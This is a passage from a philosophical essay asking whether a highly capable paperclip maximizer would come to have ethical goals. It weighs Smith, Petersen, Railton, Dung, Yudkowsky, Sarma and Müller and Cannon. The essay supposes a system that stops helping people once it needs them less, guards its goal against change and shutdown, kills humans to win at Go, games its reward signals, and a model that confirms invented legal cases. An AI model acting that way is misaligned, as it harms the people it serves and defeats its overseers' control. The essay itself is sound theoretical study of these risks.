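Smith has since rebuilt the argument to rely mainly on robustness. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he hoped that careful moral argument would lead ideal reasoners to want the same things, but in 2024 he called that attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each consider the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them began from credible premises, and the argument was supposed to establish what is desirable.

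The new argument has no moral premises. Smith now says that an ideal agent robustly does what it has most reason to do, meaning that it does so in any circumstances it might be in and not by luck. People who agree on this can still disagree about what reasons there are. Smith compares their theories in two respects, favoring those that explain as much with fewer assumptions and those that make the ideal agent's success more robust.

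He first improves Hume's theory by giving the ideal agent self-control. This need not be mysterious, since an agent who notices that he is about to act against his own judgement might pinch himself, and the pain might bring his desires back into line. But the agent's success is still fragile, because what he wants now for the future may conflict with what he will want then, and other people may get in his way. Hume's followers can stipulate that his desires never conflict over time, and that other people share his aims, live too far away to matter or are too weak to stop him. He would still fail in nearby possible situations where these stipulations don't hold.

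Smith's own ideal agent desires to help and not to interfere, and lives among other ideal agents with the same desires. Lacking either desire counts as a fault, which an agent can correct by self-control. So if an agent loses the desire not to interfere, he can still get himself to hold back, and the others can do the same for him. Hume's agent has no such protection, since on Hume's view lacking the desire is not a fault.

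A superintelligent system might be protected by its power instead. If it were far stronger than everyone else, people couldn't stop it in any nearby situation, and its success would be robust without any concern for them. It could also prevent clashes over time by keeping its final goal fixed. Smith can answer that he is comparing accounts of what makes any agent ideal, and that two equally powerful systems with opposed goals could not both succeed in this way. This is a good answer to the general question, but it doesn't show that a system without rivals is fragile.

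The 2024 paper also narrows the conclusion. Smith no longer thinks that ideal agents must agree in everything they want. He now holds that they have reason to help and not to interfere, and otherwise to do whatever they want. He concedes that the relative weights of these reasons are very vague, citing Bukoski on this problem, and leaves it partly to social rules to make them more precise. An ideal agent could therefore be devoted to paperclips, as long as its desires to help and not to interfere came first. The theory excludes a final goal that takes priority over everyone's capacities, but it doesn't specify exactly how many paperclip factories an ideal agent may build.

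### Why an ideal agent's desires should matter to the rest of us

Even if ideal agents want to help, other agents may not have a reason to. Bukoski argues that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In Smith's earlier work, the ideal counterpart whose desires determine our reasons is fully rational, in that nobody could rationally criticise her desires. In the derivation, the ideal agent is one who is excellent by the standards of the kind *agent*. These might be different people.

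Lindeman replies that Smith needs to connect the two at only one point. A fully rational counterpart must have true beliefs about what is desirable, and not by luck. If she lacked the desire not to interfere with her own inquiries, some other desire might lead her to corrupt those beliefs, and it would be only luck if none did. So she must have any desire that keeps the capacities of an excellent agent working, for the same reason that she must be well informed.

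This reply is convincing about the desire to leave one's own inquiries alone, but less so about the desire to help strangers, which protects an agent's beliefs only if she might one day depend on those strangers. Lindeman is not sure that Smith's project succeeds. She leaves him to defend his accounts of reasons and of what agents are for, and she doesn't address Bukoski's complaint that the resulting morality departs too far from ordinary morality.

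Enoch (2019), in *Constitutivism*, raises a version of his shmagency objection against Smith, asking why we should care about the function of agency at all. If Smith answers that this is what "reason" means, Enoch thinks Smith has given a linguistic solution to a problem that isn't about language. Smith (2015), in *The Magic of Constitutivism*, quotes a similar suspicion from Eric Wiland, who compares extracting reasons from agency to claiming to pull rabbits out of hats.

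Lindeman answers that Smith only has to explain why there are reasons that apply to every agent, which he can do without making anyone care about them. That seems right as a defence of step 1, because a standard can bind someone who doesn't care about it. But it doesn't help with step 6. A paperclip maximizer could agree that it has a reason, in Smith's sense, not to interfere with people, and agreeing would not by itself change any of its plans.

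### Putting the paperclip maximizer through the derivation

The derivation begins with someone who wants to believe something whether or not it is true. The maximizer has no such desire, since it wants there to be paperclips, and believing that there are many would not satisfy it. The derivation would apply to a system that wanted only to *believe* that there were many paperclips, because it could satisfy that desire most easily by deceiving itself. Smith can still say that the maximizer is less than ideal, because its two capacities would conflict if it had different desires. But then he is criticising it for a conflict that it does not have and may never have.

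The step about time is more difficult for the paperclip maximizer. It has reason to set traps for its future self in case it loses interest in paperclips, which is the behaviour Smith thinks less than ideal. But it may be able to avoid this by fixing its goal so firmly that it never acquires a new one, because then there would be no later desires to frustrate. It isn't clear from the derivation whether fixing one's own desires counts as interfering with one's later capacities.

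The maximizer plainly fails to meet the standards of agency when they are extended to other people. It will help people or leave them alone when that produces more paperclips, and otherwise it will interfere with them. On Smith's theory, it has a reason not to interfere, because its ideal counterpart would want it not to. Smith thinks an agent can have such reasons only if it can grasp that others could criticise it for ignoring them. The maximizer presumably can, since it could hardly predict human behaviour otherwise.

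So the maximizer is a defective agent. That it is defective doesn't show that it is impossible, or that making it more capable would remove the defect. The six-step argument works only if "more fully an agent" means the same thing throughout, and under Smith's theory the phrase could mean two things. If it means having more of the two capacities, capability does make a system more fully an agent, but the maximizer can have a great deal of both without caring about anyone. If it means coming closer to Smith's ideal, including its desires, the maximizer is far from that ideal and step 3 is no longer a truism. To defend it, someone would have to show that better prediction and planning tend to bring the two desires with them.

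Smith comes closest to this view in his account of blame. He holds that agents who fail to help are responsible to the extent that they could have recognised and responded to arguments like his own. A very capable system could certainly follow those arguments. It would then have less of an excuse than most people if following such an argument is enough to be able to act on it, which Hume would deny.

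### Accuracy as a policy

Like Smith's ideal agent, the maximizer has reason to keep its beliefs accurate, so it could adopt a policy of never interfering with its own inquiries, purely as a means. If this policy served the same function as the intrinsic desire that Smith introduces, we would have no reason to think that ideal agents need the desire, and Smith could not then extend it to other people.

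In ordinary circumstances, the policy does the same job, and it may even be universal. Leffler (2023), in *A Reason to Know*, argues that everyone has a reason to know their surroundings, even if all our reasons depend on our desires. A follower of Hume who accepted this could explain why every agent should care about accuracy without adding anything to Hume's picture of an ideal agent.

Smith can point to cases where the policy and the desire lead to different choices. Suppose the owner of a thousand factories offers to convert them all to paperclips if the maximizer will edit its memory so that it believes Paris is in Spain. The false belief would barely hinder its pursuit of paperclips, so it accepts. It has put its capacity to get what it wants ahead of its capacity to know the world. An agent with the dominant desire Smith describes would refuse, which is what he means by calling its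 knowledge more robust.

A follower of Hume may wonder what is good about refusing. The maximizer isn't torn when it accepts the offer, since it knows exactly what it wants and what it must give up to get it. The agent who refuses gives up a thousand factories. Smith has to answer that an ideal agent gives up nothing it wants more by refusing, because its dominant desire is to leave its own inquiries alone. But this is true only once we have given it that desire. A dominant desire to make paperclips would also settle every conflict between knowledge and paperclips, in favour of paperclips. Smith needs to say why knowledge should win. His best reply is probably that knowing the world is part of being an agent, whereas wanting paperclips is not.

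The maximizer could also make its policy permanent. If it foresaw that accepting such offers would lead to more and more of them, it might alter itself so that it could never again trade accuracy for anything. It would then refuse as reliably as Smith's agent does. Smith could object that this reliability is partly luck, because the system would not have made the change if it had wanted something else, but accuracy is useful for almost any goal, so little luck is involved. Smith also proposes comparing theories by how much they assume, and the theory without compulsory desires appears to assume less. Smith counts the two theories as equal because neither includes anything non-natural, but one could reasonably count the additional desires too.

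None of this would matter much for other people if the policy extended to them as the desire is supposed to. Lindeman considers a similar proposal, on which the only thing an ideal agent wants for its own sake is that its own capacities stay in good order, and it helps others when it sees that doing so will serve that end. She replies that even a fully informed agent wouldn't know the future and couldn't always tell whose help it would need, so an agent who wants to help everyone is safer.

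A maximizer could treat this uncertainty like any other, by estimating how likely it is to need someone and weighing that against what it would give up by helping them. At first it might be very considerate, since it would need engineers, suppliers and people to run the power stations. As it became more capable, it would need fewer of these people and learn to predict more accurately which ones. Its reasons for helping would weaken as its knowledge and its ability to get what it wants increased.

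## The view that a superintelligence would reason its way to ethical goals

The paperclip maximizer in these examples always has a clear goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system whose abilities dwarf ours, could start out with one. He argues that it would have to work out what its goal was, and that doing this well would lead it to take everybody's goals into account. If he is right, greater capability would change a system's goals, which is the part of the six-step argument that Smith's theory leaves unsupported. Petersen says he is playing devil's advocate against Bostrom, and he builds the argument almost entirely from claims that Bostrom accepts.

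### What counts as a paperclip

An instruction to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open what counts as a paperclip. Petersen asks whether staples, C-clamps, clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation would count. Engineers could settle some of these questions in advance, but not all. Showing the system a sample and asking for more things like it would not help, because they would have to specify in what respect the things should be alike. It matters a great deal to us whether something is a paperclip only if somebody might use it. If so, a system that turned all the paper and all the people into "paperclips" would have made none, because nobody would be left to use them.

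A system with a complex goal has to learn the goal's details. It can learn a means by testing it against a goal. If mining ore leads to more paperclips, it keeps mining, and otherwise it tries something else. But there is no further goal against which to test a final goal. If the system revises its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to reveal a deeper goal, which was the final one all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the system hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, holds that a fully autonomous system could change its final goals guided by its values, but a follower of Hume will say that those values were its final goals.

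Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning fills in ends that are too abstract. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, seems to learn that good cheer is worth more than money. We could say that he found a better means to the happiness he always wanted, but "happiness" is so vague that there is no sharp line between finding the means to it and finding out what he really wants.

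This kind of reasoning is guided by coherence, a good overall fit among goals, beliefs and plans, any of which may need revising. A goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres would be incoherent, and so would a goal of making clips from a material the system believed did not exist. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, compares the task to seating guests at a wedding, where you score each pair for how well they get on and then look for the arrangement with the highest total.

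For a more technical model he turns to Bostrom, who discusses a system that considers many possible utility functions. A utility function gives a score to every way the world might be. The system assigns each function a probability of being the right one and acts on the weighted average:

estimated value of world *w* = sum over all *i* of *U<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) × P(*U<sub>i</sub>* is right, given *w*)

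The words "given *w*" matter most to Petersen, because they mean that what the system believes about the world affects what it takes its goal to be.

### Hortense and her Tuesdays

The next step in the argument concerns coherence over time. Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday, and Bostrom thought this man could still be a superb planner. Petersen finds that hard to believe once we look at how such a person would have to live. He takes the details from Sharon Street, who calls her version of the character Hortense.

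Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that once Tuesday is no longer in the future, she will be horrified and cancel. To get her way, she has to outwit her Tuesday self, who will know every detail of the plan, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. Street describes such a person as "at war with herself".

Bostrom holds that almost any intelligent system will try to keep its final goals from changing, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. He calls this goal-content integrity. Petersen replies that Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, so by Bostrom's standard she reasons badly about means.

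He also concludes that agents in general are unified by nature. We are tempted to say that two agents share Hortense's body, and he thinks the temptation comes from what agents are. A settled plan relies on cooperation from your later selves, and if you picture a later self with fundamentally different final goals, you are arguably picturing a different person.

Hortense's trouble comes from the reversal, though, and a piece of software with the same problem might fix it by deleting its concern for pain on the present Tuesday. It would then always be indifferent to pain on Tuesdays and have no later self to plot against. Street, who wants to defend the rationality of this indifference, describes a similar man, whose mind changes each Tuesday so that he feels pain but doesn't mind it. Petersen agrees that this man would be coherent, and explains that he is really avoiding the distress that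 pain normally causes, every day of the week. Hortense's case therefore suggests that an agent's final goals must hold steady, but a steady desire for paperclips would also meet that requirement.

### From copies to everyone

So far the system only has to cooperate with its future selves, and Petersen next asks what counts as a future self. This is usually easy to answer for people, because each of us has one body. Software can copy itself, swap memories and run in many places at once. Bostrom describes a population of such programs as a "functional soup", which we might divide into "teleological threads", groups of processes that pursue the same goal. There may be no fact about whether the program that carries out a plan tomorrow is the same one that made it today. Bostrom thinks this needn't matter to the program as long as the goal continues.

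Thomas Nagel and Parfit both tried to extend concern for one's own future into concern for other people. The standard objection is that you are compensated when you go without something for your future self, because you get the benefit later, but not when you do it for a stranger. Petersen answers that this assumes a clear fact about which future person is you, and there may be no such fact for software that can copy itself. He calls a future self or descendant on the same thread a *successor*, and a past self or ancestor a *predecessor*.

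The argument then extends to the maximizer's predecessors, who include the people who designed it. Because the maximizer aims its successors at its own goal, it must see that its predecessors aimed it at theirs. To learn what its goal is, it will therefore ask why its designers wanted paperclips, and it will settle on making useful ones.

Its designer might want revenge on her first boss. But she is a successor too, and the system will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other people. It ends up considering the goals of all creatures, many of which conflict. It resolves these conflicts as it does those among its own considerations, by looking for the most coherent resolution. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

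Korsgaard's argument also starts from the unity of agents, but she draws a stronger conclusion from it. As Petersen describes her tradition, anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical. He calls this "highly controversial" and doesn't rely on it, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. His argument instead adds some beliefs about the world, such as that there are no sharp lines between persons. A system that was coherent but lacked these beliefs could remain selfish. Capability therefore has a clearer role in his argument than in hers, because a more intelligent system is more likely to have these beliefs and to work out what follows from them. His argument also doesn't depend on degrees of agency. On his view Hortense is more like two agents than one poor agent, so someone who rejected step 2 could still accept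 his conclusion.

### Thirty per cent

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He finds each link in his argument plausible but recognises that they are much less likely to all hold together. Six independent, equally likely links would each need a probability of about 82% to give 30% overall. He would have given a higher figure before he read Bostrom's book, and he expects that Bostrom would give a lower one. He thinks 30% is high enough to affect how money should be divided between AI safety and people who are starving today, but he still wants us to be very cautious.

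He also makes an exception for goals simple enough that a system doesn't need to learn them. Engineers might specify a clip of a certain alloy, shape and range of sizes, each to a precise tolerance, and have the system make as many as possible. If a superintelligence could start from such a goal, he says, we would "still be in serious trouble". He is slightly inclined to think it couldn't, because a system with a very wide range of means may have a complex goal even if its engineers specified a simple one, though he offers this only as a possibility.

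Petersen has since sounded less hopeful. In a note to the 2020 paper, he calls his earlier argument the best comfort he could come up with in response to Bostrom, and says that it was "pretty cold". His CV, last updated in March 2026, lists grants for technical work on AI alignment and several recent talks on "agents who give a damn". The abstract of a 2025 talk, *Desire homuncularism*, proposes that complex desires about the world must consist of simpler ones. If that is right, the precise-clip system might not really want clips, and the exception would shrink. But we would be no safer, because, as Petersen points out in the 2020 paper, a system that acts as if it valued paperclips above everything is equally dangerous whether or not philosophers think it has real values.

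### Looking backwards

Petersen describes the step from successors to predecessors as his own addition, and it looks like the weakest. Hortense illustrates the difficulty. Before Tuesday, she has a reason to control her Tuesday self, because that is how she gets what she wants. On Tuesday, the same principle gives her no reason to follow the earlier plan, so she cancels. Goal-content integrity concerns what an agent can still bring about. A maximizer can get more paperclips by keeping its successors loyal, but it can get more by being loyal to its makers only if they can help or hinder it.

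People know something about where their desires came from. The 2020 paper describes how evolution leads people to reproduce through many smaller rewards, such as those for eating and sex, but Petersen doesn't infer that reproduction is our one true goal. Petersen could reply that evolution has no intentions for us to respect. But parents do have intentions, and a daughter can understand why her father wanted her to become a doctor and still become a violinist.

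Petersen's best reply is that the daughter already knows what she wants and the system doesn't. Someone puzzled by a vague instruction will ask what its author had in mind. Whether the system has reason to ask depends on what its goal refers to. Bostrom's example is a system whose goal is to realise the values described in a certain envelope. This system would have reason to learn about the person who wrote the description, because its goal refers to what he wrote.

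If a superintelligence's goal was only to make things that fit the word "paperclip", it could settle unclear cases however it liked. It would get far more paperclips by deciding that 20-nanometre scraps of wire count. In 2020 Petersen discussed this danger as "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. We do this when we adjust our desires to fit the facts, such as by deciding that we never wanted the grapes we can't reach. The search for coherence may even encourage thinkful wishing, because an easily satisfied goal fits very well with a system's beliefs about what it can do.

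The argument also depends on timing. Once the system has a definite goal, it has reason to protect that goal, and the thread that the goal defines leaves out everyone who doesn't share it. If it wants paperclips, the blurred line between itself and its copies extends its concern only to other things that want paperclips. Petersen says that while the system is still learning, there is no settled fact about who belongs to its thread. So it would have to consult everybody before settling on a goal. Even then, the lack of a sharp line between its goals and ours wouldn't make ours count equally, because things can differ clearly without a sharp line between them.

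### Whether training counts as learning

Petersen supposes that engineers must either write out a complex goal or leave the system to learn it by reasoning. Training may be a third option. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function that scores the system's behavior, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that the reward function seems to determine such systems' final goals, if they have any, independently of their own reasoning. Bostrom likewise thinks that such a system learns only which means work.

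Petersen counts an improvement as learning only when one cognitive function adjusts others in response to feedback. If cosmic rays rearranged his brain and he thought better as a result, he wouldn't have learned anything. Training does use feedback, so it isn't arbitrary as cosmic rays are, but the system needn't take any part in judging its goal. Training could give it a complex goal that was already fixed, much as people like salty snacks without having reasoned their way to liking them. Petersen's argument wouldn't apply to this system, because it would have a complex goal without needing to learn one.

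Petersen's partial answer is to use many rewards. A system that gets its reward from camera images of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire going in and the tinkle of clips landing on the pile, cheating becomes harder, and the system has to balance the signals. This became his main proposal in 2020, and he calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for blended goals. To teach a system to value human happiness, we might reward it for signs such as smiles, laughter, contented sighs and the absence of coercion. The system might then form the theory that a single thing underlies most of these signs, though Petersen stresses that this is only a possibility.

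This proposal makes the system reason about its own goal, as the 2016 argument requires, but it also makes the outcome depend much more on the designers. Petersen now says that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake. It needs some desires to reconcile, and different starting desires will lead to different goals. He calls the difficulty of choosing the right mixture of desires the recipe problem, and fears that our first attempt with a superintelligence would probably be our last. In 2016, even a system that began with the goal of making paperclips was supposed to reason its way to ethics, but by 2020 the designers had to give it the right desires first.

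### Learning about the world and learning to care

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests another reason to expect ethics from very capable systems, based on how children learn. The ability to respond properly to evidence and the ability to respond properly to ethically relevant features, such as harm and unfairness, may have a common root. If so, no one could easily remove the second without seriously damaging the first. By contrast, if engineers added ethics to a finished intelligence, someone could remove it and leave the system just as intelligent.

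An infant has to trust her own eyes and memory before she has evidence that they are reliable, because she can only get that evidence by using them. She must also give people some provisional trust, or she will never find out whom to trust. Railton concludes that a disposition to cooperate is as much a part of human learning as perception or memory. In their second year, children spontaneously help strangers who are failing at a task, and by three or four they question adults' rules that seem harmful or unfair. To predict what people will do, a child has to represent their wishes and beliefs, and she needs the same skill to treat them well.

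Some of Railton's evidence concerns adults. Psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention and impulse control, and with foreseeing bad results even for themselves. He also polls his students on trolley problems. About 75% say you shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five workers. Some psychologists attribute this answer to a gut reaction against using physical force, but 60% to 70% of the students also say you shouldn't lure the man onto the track by beckoning to him. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing him, and they respond similarly to the beckoning. Railton infers that their ethical judgements draw on a general ability to predict people's behaviour. He admits these polls aren't controlled experiments. Even if he is right, that ability can also serve unethical goals, since a con artist benefits from knowing what makes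 people trust each other.

Railton accepts that some intelligent, manipulative people benefit greatly from a cooperative community. He replies that exploiting such a community is not the same as being able to build one, and that no known society consists mostly of such people. His example is self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much better if they shared their data than if each kept its data to itself. But the cars could share all their data with one another without caring about pedestrians. Copies of a paperclip maximizer would also have good reason to trust one another, since they all have the same goal.

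Railton expects a superintelligence should be able to see that people are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if it has grown up socially among us. But a system could see this and still abandon us when it stopped being true. Railton's hopes seem to depend on what we do. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview, *Peter Railton on moral learning and metaethics in AI systems*, the host presents moral learning as something AI systems will need as they take on social roles. In *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, Railton (2022) was still exploring how we might "programme ethics into AI".

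Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without wanting to act on those answers. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would hardly ever have a reason to adopt a better one.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that moral understanding is enough, but Railton claims more. He defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as the ability to notice ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. In his account of infants, the willingness to cooperate comes first and helps make the understanding possible. Dung can accept this about infants, and he notes that Railton's claim implies only that an immoral superintelligence is unlikely, not that it is impossible. To show that it isn't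 unlikely, Dung would need a reason to think that AI systems can get the understanding without the willingness, perhaps by learning from what cooperative people have written.

Dung also considers the objection that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He replies that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This seems to leave out most of what people care about for its own sake, including whatever changed in Scrooge. He also replies that AI systems may differ from us, because training sets their final goals by a process separate from their reasoning. This second reply is stronger, and it applies to Petersen as well as to Railton. To answer it, Petersen would have to show that a trained system still has something to learn about what it wants.

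## The view that optimization power and agency come apart

Petersen and Railton both expect a very capable system to think about what it wants. Those who deny step 3 of the six-step argument think a system could become arbitrarily capable without ever thinking about what it wants. If they are right, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might be a poor agent, or no agent at all, and its capability would give us no reason to expect it to meet the standards of agency.

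### Ten switches

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a way to measure the ability to bring about outcomes. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and some account of how likely each outcome would be if nothing were steering. We then work out the probability *p* that chance alone would produce an outcome at least as good, by that ranking, as the one the system reached. Its optimization power, in bits, is:

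optimization power = log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*)

Each extra bit means hitting a target half the size.

For example, a panel of ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, has 1,024 possible settings. A system that prefers as many switches on as possible, and reliably turns on all ten, reaches the setting it ranks first. Chance would produce that setting once in 1,024 tries, so the system scores 10 bits. If it turns on only eight, 56 settings are at least as good as the one it reached, and its score falls to about 4.2 bits.

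Now reverse the ranking, so that the system prefers the switches off. If it reliably turns off all ten, it scores 10 bits again.

We can define the score for any ranking of outcomes, but this doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because it doesn't show that a system with any given ranking could exist. A system's goal can also limit its score. A reader commenting under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. About half the possible outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and harnesses the power of a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

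Another reader points out that if the village idiot learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he would have more optimization power than Einstein. Yudkowsky himself defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a number of bits in a single domain. His definition is close to what we have been calling capability.

### What the bits leave out

This measure of optimization power doesn't take unity, reflection or endorsement into account. Natural selection scores very high on it, because chance would almost never assemble an eye, yet natural selection has no point of view. One of Yudkowsky's readers calls a program that plays provably perfect checkers the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, and such a program can play perfectly without having any opinion about checkers.

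A constitutivist like Korsgaard would say that such a program has no standpoint from which to consider whether to act on its goal. A planner has to calculate which of two factories would make more paperclips, but unless it can also consider whether to make paperclips, its actions are at best what Korsgaard calls animal rather than self-conscious.

The measure would have trouble detecting such a standpoint even if a system had one. Suppose a burglar is halfway through a window when he thinks about the family asleep upstairs, decides he has no business robbing them and goes home. If we rank outcomes by how much jewellery he gets, he did very badly. But we could also say that he had always ranked going home above robbing a sleeping family, in which case he got what he most wanted. Yudkowsky credits something with a goal if doing so gives us a shorter description of what it will do. By that test,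 it may be hard to tell a change of mind from a slightly more complicated goal.

Some researchers define agency so that optimization power is enough for it. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, define agency as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal". Like Smith's theory, this definition makes step 3 nearly true by definition. But it puts no limit on which goals a system can steer towards, so it doesn't support step 5. A constitutivist could accept this use of the word "agent" and still insist that the standards in step 5 apply only to something that can reflect on what it is doing.

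### Boundaries that no reward can outweigh

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that many of the systems we now build can't have such a standpoint because of the way they work. The argument is about *normative standing*, which Sarma defines as "the architectural capacity to be governed by norms".

A rule forbids a particular output, whereas a norm in this sense, such as the norm against asserting things without enough evidence, applies to situations that nobody listed in advance. Sarma compares a witness with a courtroom recording. Both may produce the same true sentence, but the norm of honest testimony binds only the witness, who can follow or break it.

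Sarma sets two conditions for normative standing:

- **Incommensurability.** The system treats some boundaries as absolute, and doesn't weigh them against other things it values.
- **Apophatic responsiveness.** When something threatens one of these boundaries, the system stops, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.

The second condition requires a kind of alarm. Sarma's example is an aircraft in a storm whose instruments give contradictory readings. The autopilot goes on calculating the best course from meaningless numbers, but a human pilot realises something is wrong and overrides it. Sarma thinks this alarm can't work by reasoning, because a monitor that reasoned would depend on the same abilities that might be failing. We would then need a second monitor to check it, then a third, and so on. The alarm must therefore interrupt the system directly, much as pain makes us pull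 a hand off a hot stove.

Sarma then argues that language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can't meet either condition. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score, and the first model is trained to score well. Because the score combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else, enough of one can make up for a lack of another. The system will give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. It also always produces whatever scores highest, so a heavy penalty on one option moves it to the next best option but never makes it stop.

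Sarma cites *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief that relied on court cases ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. In Sarma's view, the system was optimizing as usual and had no means of stopping for lack of evidence, so this was not a malfunction.

On Sarma's view, greater capability would not make an optimizing system an agent, because it would only make the imitation of judgement more convincing. "You cannot scale your way out of argmax," Sarma writes, where *argmax* is the operation of picking whichever option scores highest. Normative standing is also all or nothing on this view. Agents differ in how well they exercise it, but a system that lacks it is an instrument rather than a weak agent. Sarma therefore rejects step 3 for optimizing systems, and accepts step 2 only for things that are already agents.

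Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within the limits of objectives that someone else programmed.

### What training leaves behind

Sarma's argument requires that maximizing some objective determines every step the system takes. This is true of a program that scores all its options and picks the best. It isn't true of a typical language model in use, because the reward score is used only in training. The trained network calculates how probable each next word is. Even if it always chose the most probable word, it wouldn't be selecting for the highest reward.

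The optimization explains why the network came to be as it is, but doesn't settle how it works inside. If a mathematics teacher gives each exam a single overall mark, a student can still learn never to divide by zero, even though neat handwriting may make up for that mistake in her mark. Similarly, training on a single score could in principle produce a network with a check that stops it whatever else is at stake.

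Sarma denies this, arguing that anything training produces is "by definition, a weighted component of the reward function". But the reward function scores the network's behaviour, and a mechanism inside the network isn't a component of that function, just as the student's rule isn't a component of the marking scheme. Sarma also cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions. They are better evidence, because they show that many trained refusals can be overcome. But this evidence covers only the systems people have tested, and the conclusion is supposed to hold for systems of any scale, at any date.

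Even a program that really does maximize at every step can have absolute boundaries. A chess program that considers only legal moves will never break the rules to get a better position. Sarma would call this external management, since the programmers wrote the rules in, and would add that the rules of chess form a finite list, unlike norms. Both points are fair, but if they are the real objection, the problem is that the boundaries aren't the program's own, which is much closer to Korsgaard's concern than the claim that maximizing leaves no room for boundaries.

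### Whether people would pass

People are also the product of an optimizer, so Sarma has to explain why evolution doesn't disqualify us as agents. Sarma answers that evolution selected for fitness but left us with mechanisms that follow their own logic. A person deciding whether to tell the truth isn't calculating how many descendants she will have. So we can have the right sort of alarm even though natural selection built it.

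This is a good answer, but it applies equally to a trained network. Training selected for reward and left behind mechanisms that may follow their own logic too. If an origin in optimization doesn't disqualify people, it can't by itself disqualify AI systems. Sarma could reply that the human brain has separate circuits for overriding its impulses and that networks have nothing like them. That may be true, but someone would have to look inside the networks to find out.

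People may not meet the conditions either. Sarma says that a system that gives up a boundary under enough pressure only ever had a strong preference. Most of us would lie to escape torture. If we apply the test strictly, perhaps only Korsgaard's aristocratic soul, who stays in charge of herself even under torture, has normative standing.

Sarma avoids this result by treating a human lapse as a failure to use a capacity the person still has, but an AI system's lapse as a sign that it lacks the capacity. People also flatter each other and make up answers when they don't know, so if those failings prove that an AI system has no alarm, they should prove the same about us.

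The regress argument has a similar weakness. An alarm that doesn't reason can also break, so the regress shows only that no monitor is perfectly reliable. It is also hard to see how such an alarm could detect that the evidence for a claim is too weak. We usually have to think to discover that, whereas a hot stove hurts whether or not we think about it.

Sarma's argument for separating optimization power from agency works much better for the paperclip maximizer, as philosophers usually imagine it, than for the language models the paper is about. By stipulation, the maximizer ranks every option only by the number of paperclips it would produce and picks the highest. It could never step back from that scale, because it has no other basis for choosing.

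### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest that we can't separate optimization power and agency so easily in a system capable enough to threaten humanity. They start from the standard argument for that threat, which concludes that superintelligent AI might wipe us out. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

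Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, Bostrom's sense of the word, which is skill at finding means to an end. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the obvious repair, using instrumental intelligence in both premises, would work, because a purely instrumental system might never become dangerous. A chess program can play better than any human without representing anything beyond the board. To threaten us, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to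 keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved Go-playing program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon think this line is arbitrary. They argue that a system that can widen its frame this far should also be able to ask whether its goal is a good one.

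Their own example suggests that it isn't. The general gives up a battle to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth fighting. Similarly, all of the program's dangerous thoughts are about how to win. It needs to know a great deal about the world to have them, but it doesn't need a new attitude to winning. The distinction is between thoughts about how to reach a goal and thoughts about whether to pursue it, and a constitutivist would draw the same one.

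Müller and Cannon could still be right that no mind can think so widely without also reflecting on its goals. Their evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the result. This shows that reflection and general intelligence can go together, but not that they must. Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that would rescue the standard argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is that a system could have moral insight without being moved by it. They reply that anyone who relies on either assumption should state and defend it.

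### Reflection that serves the goal

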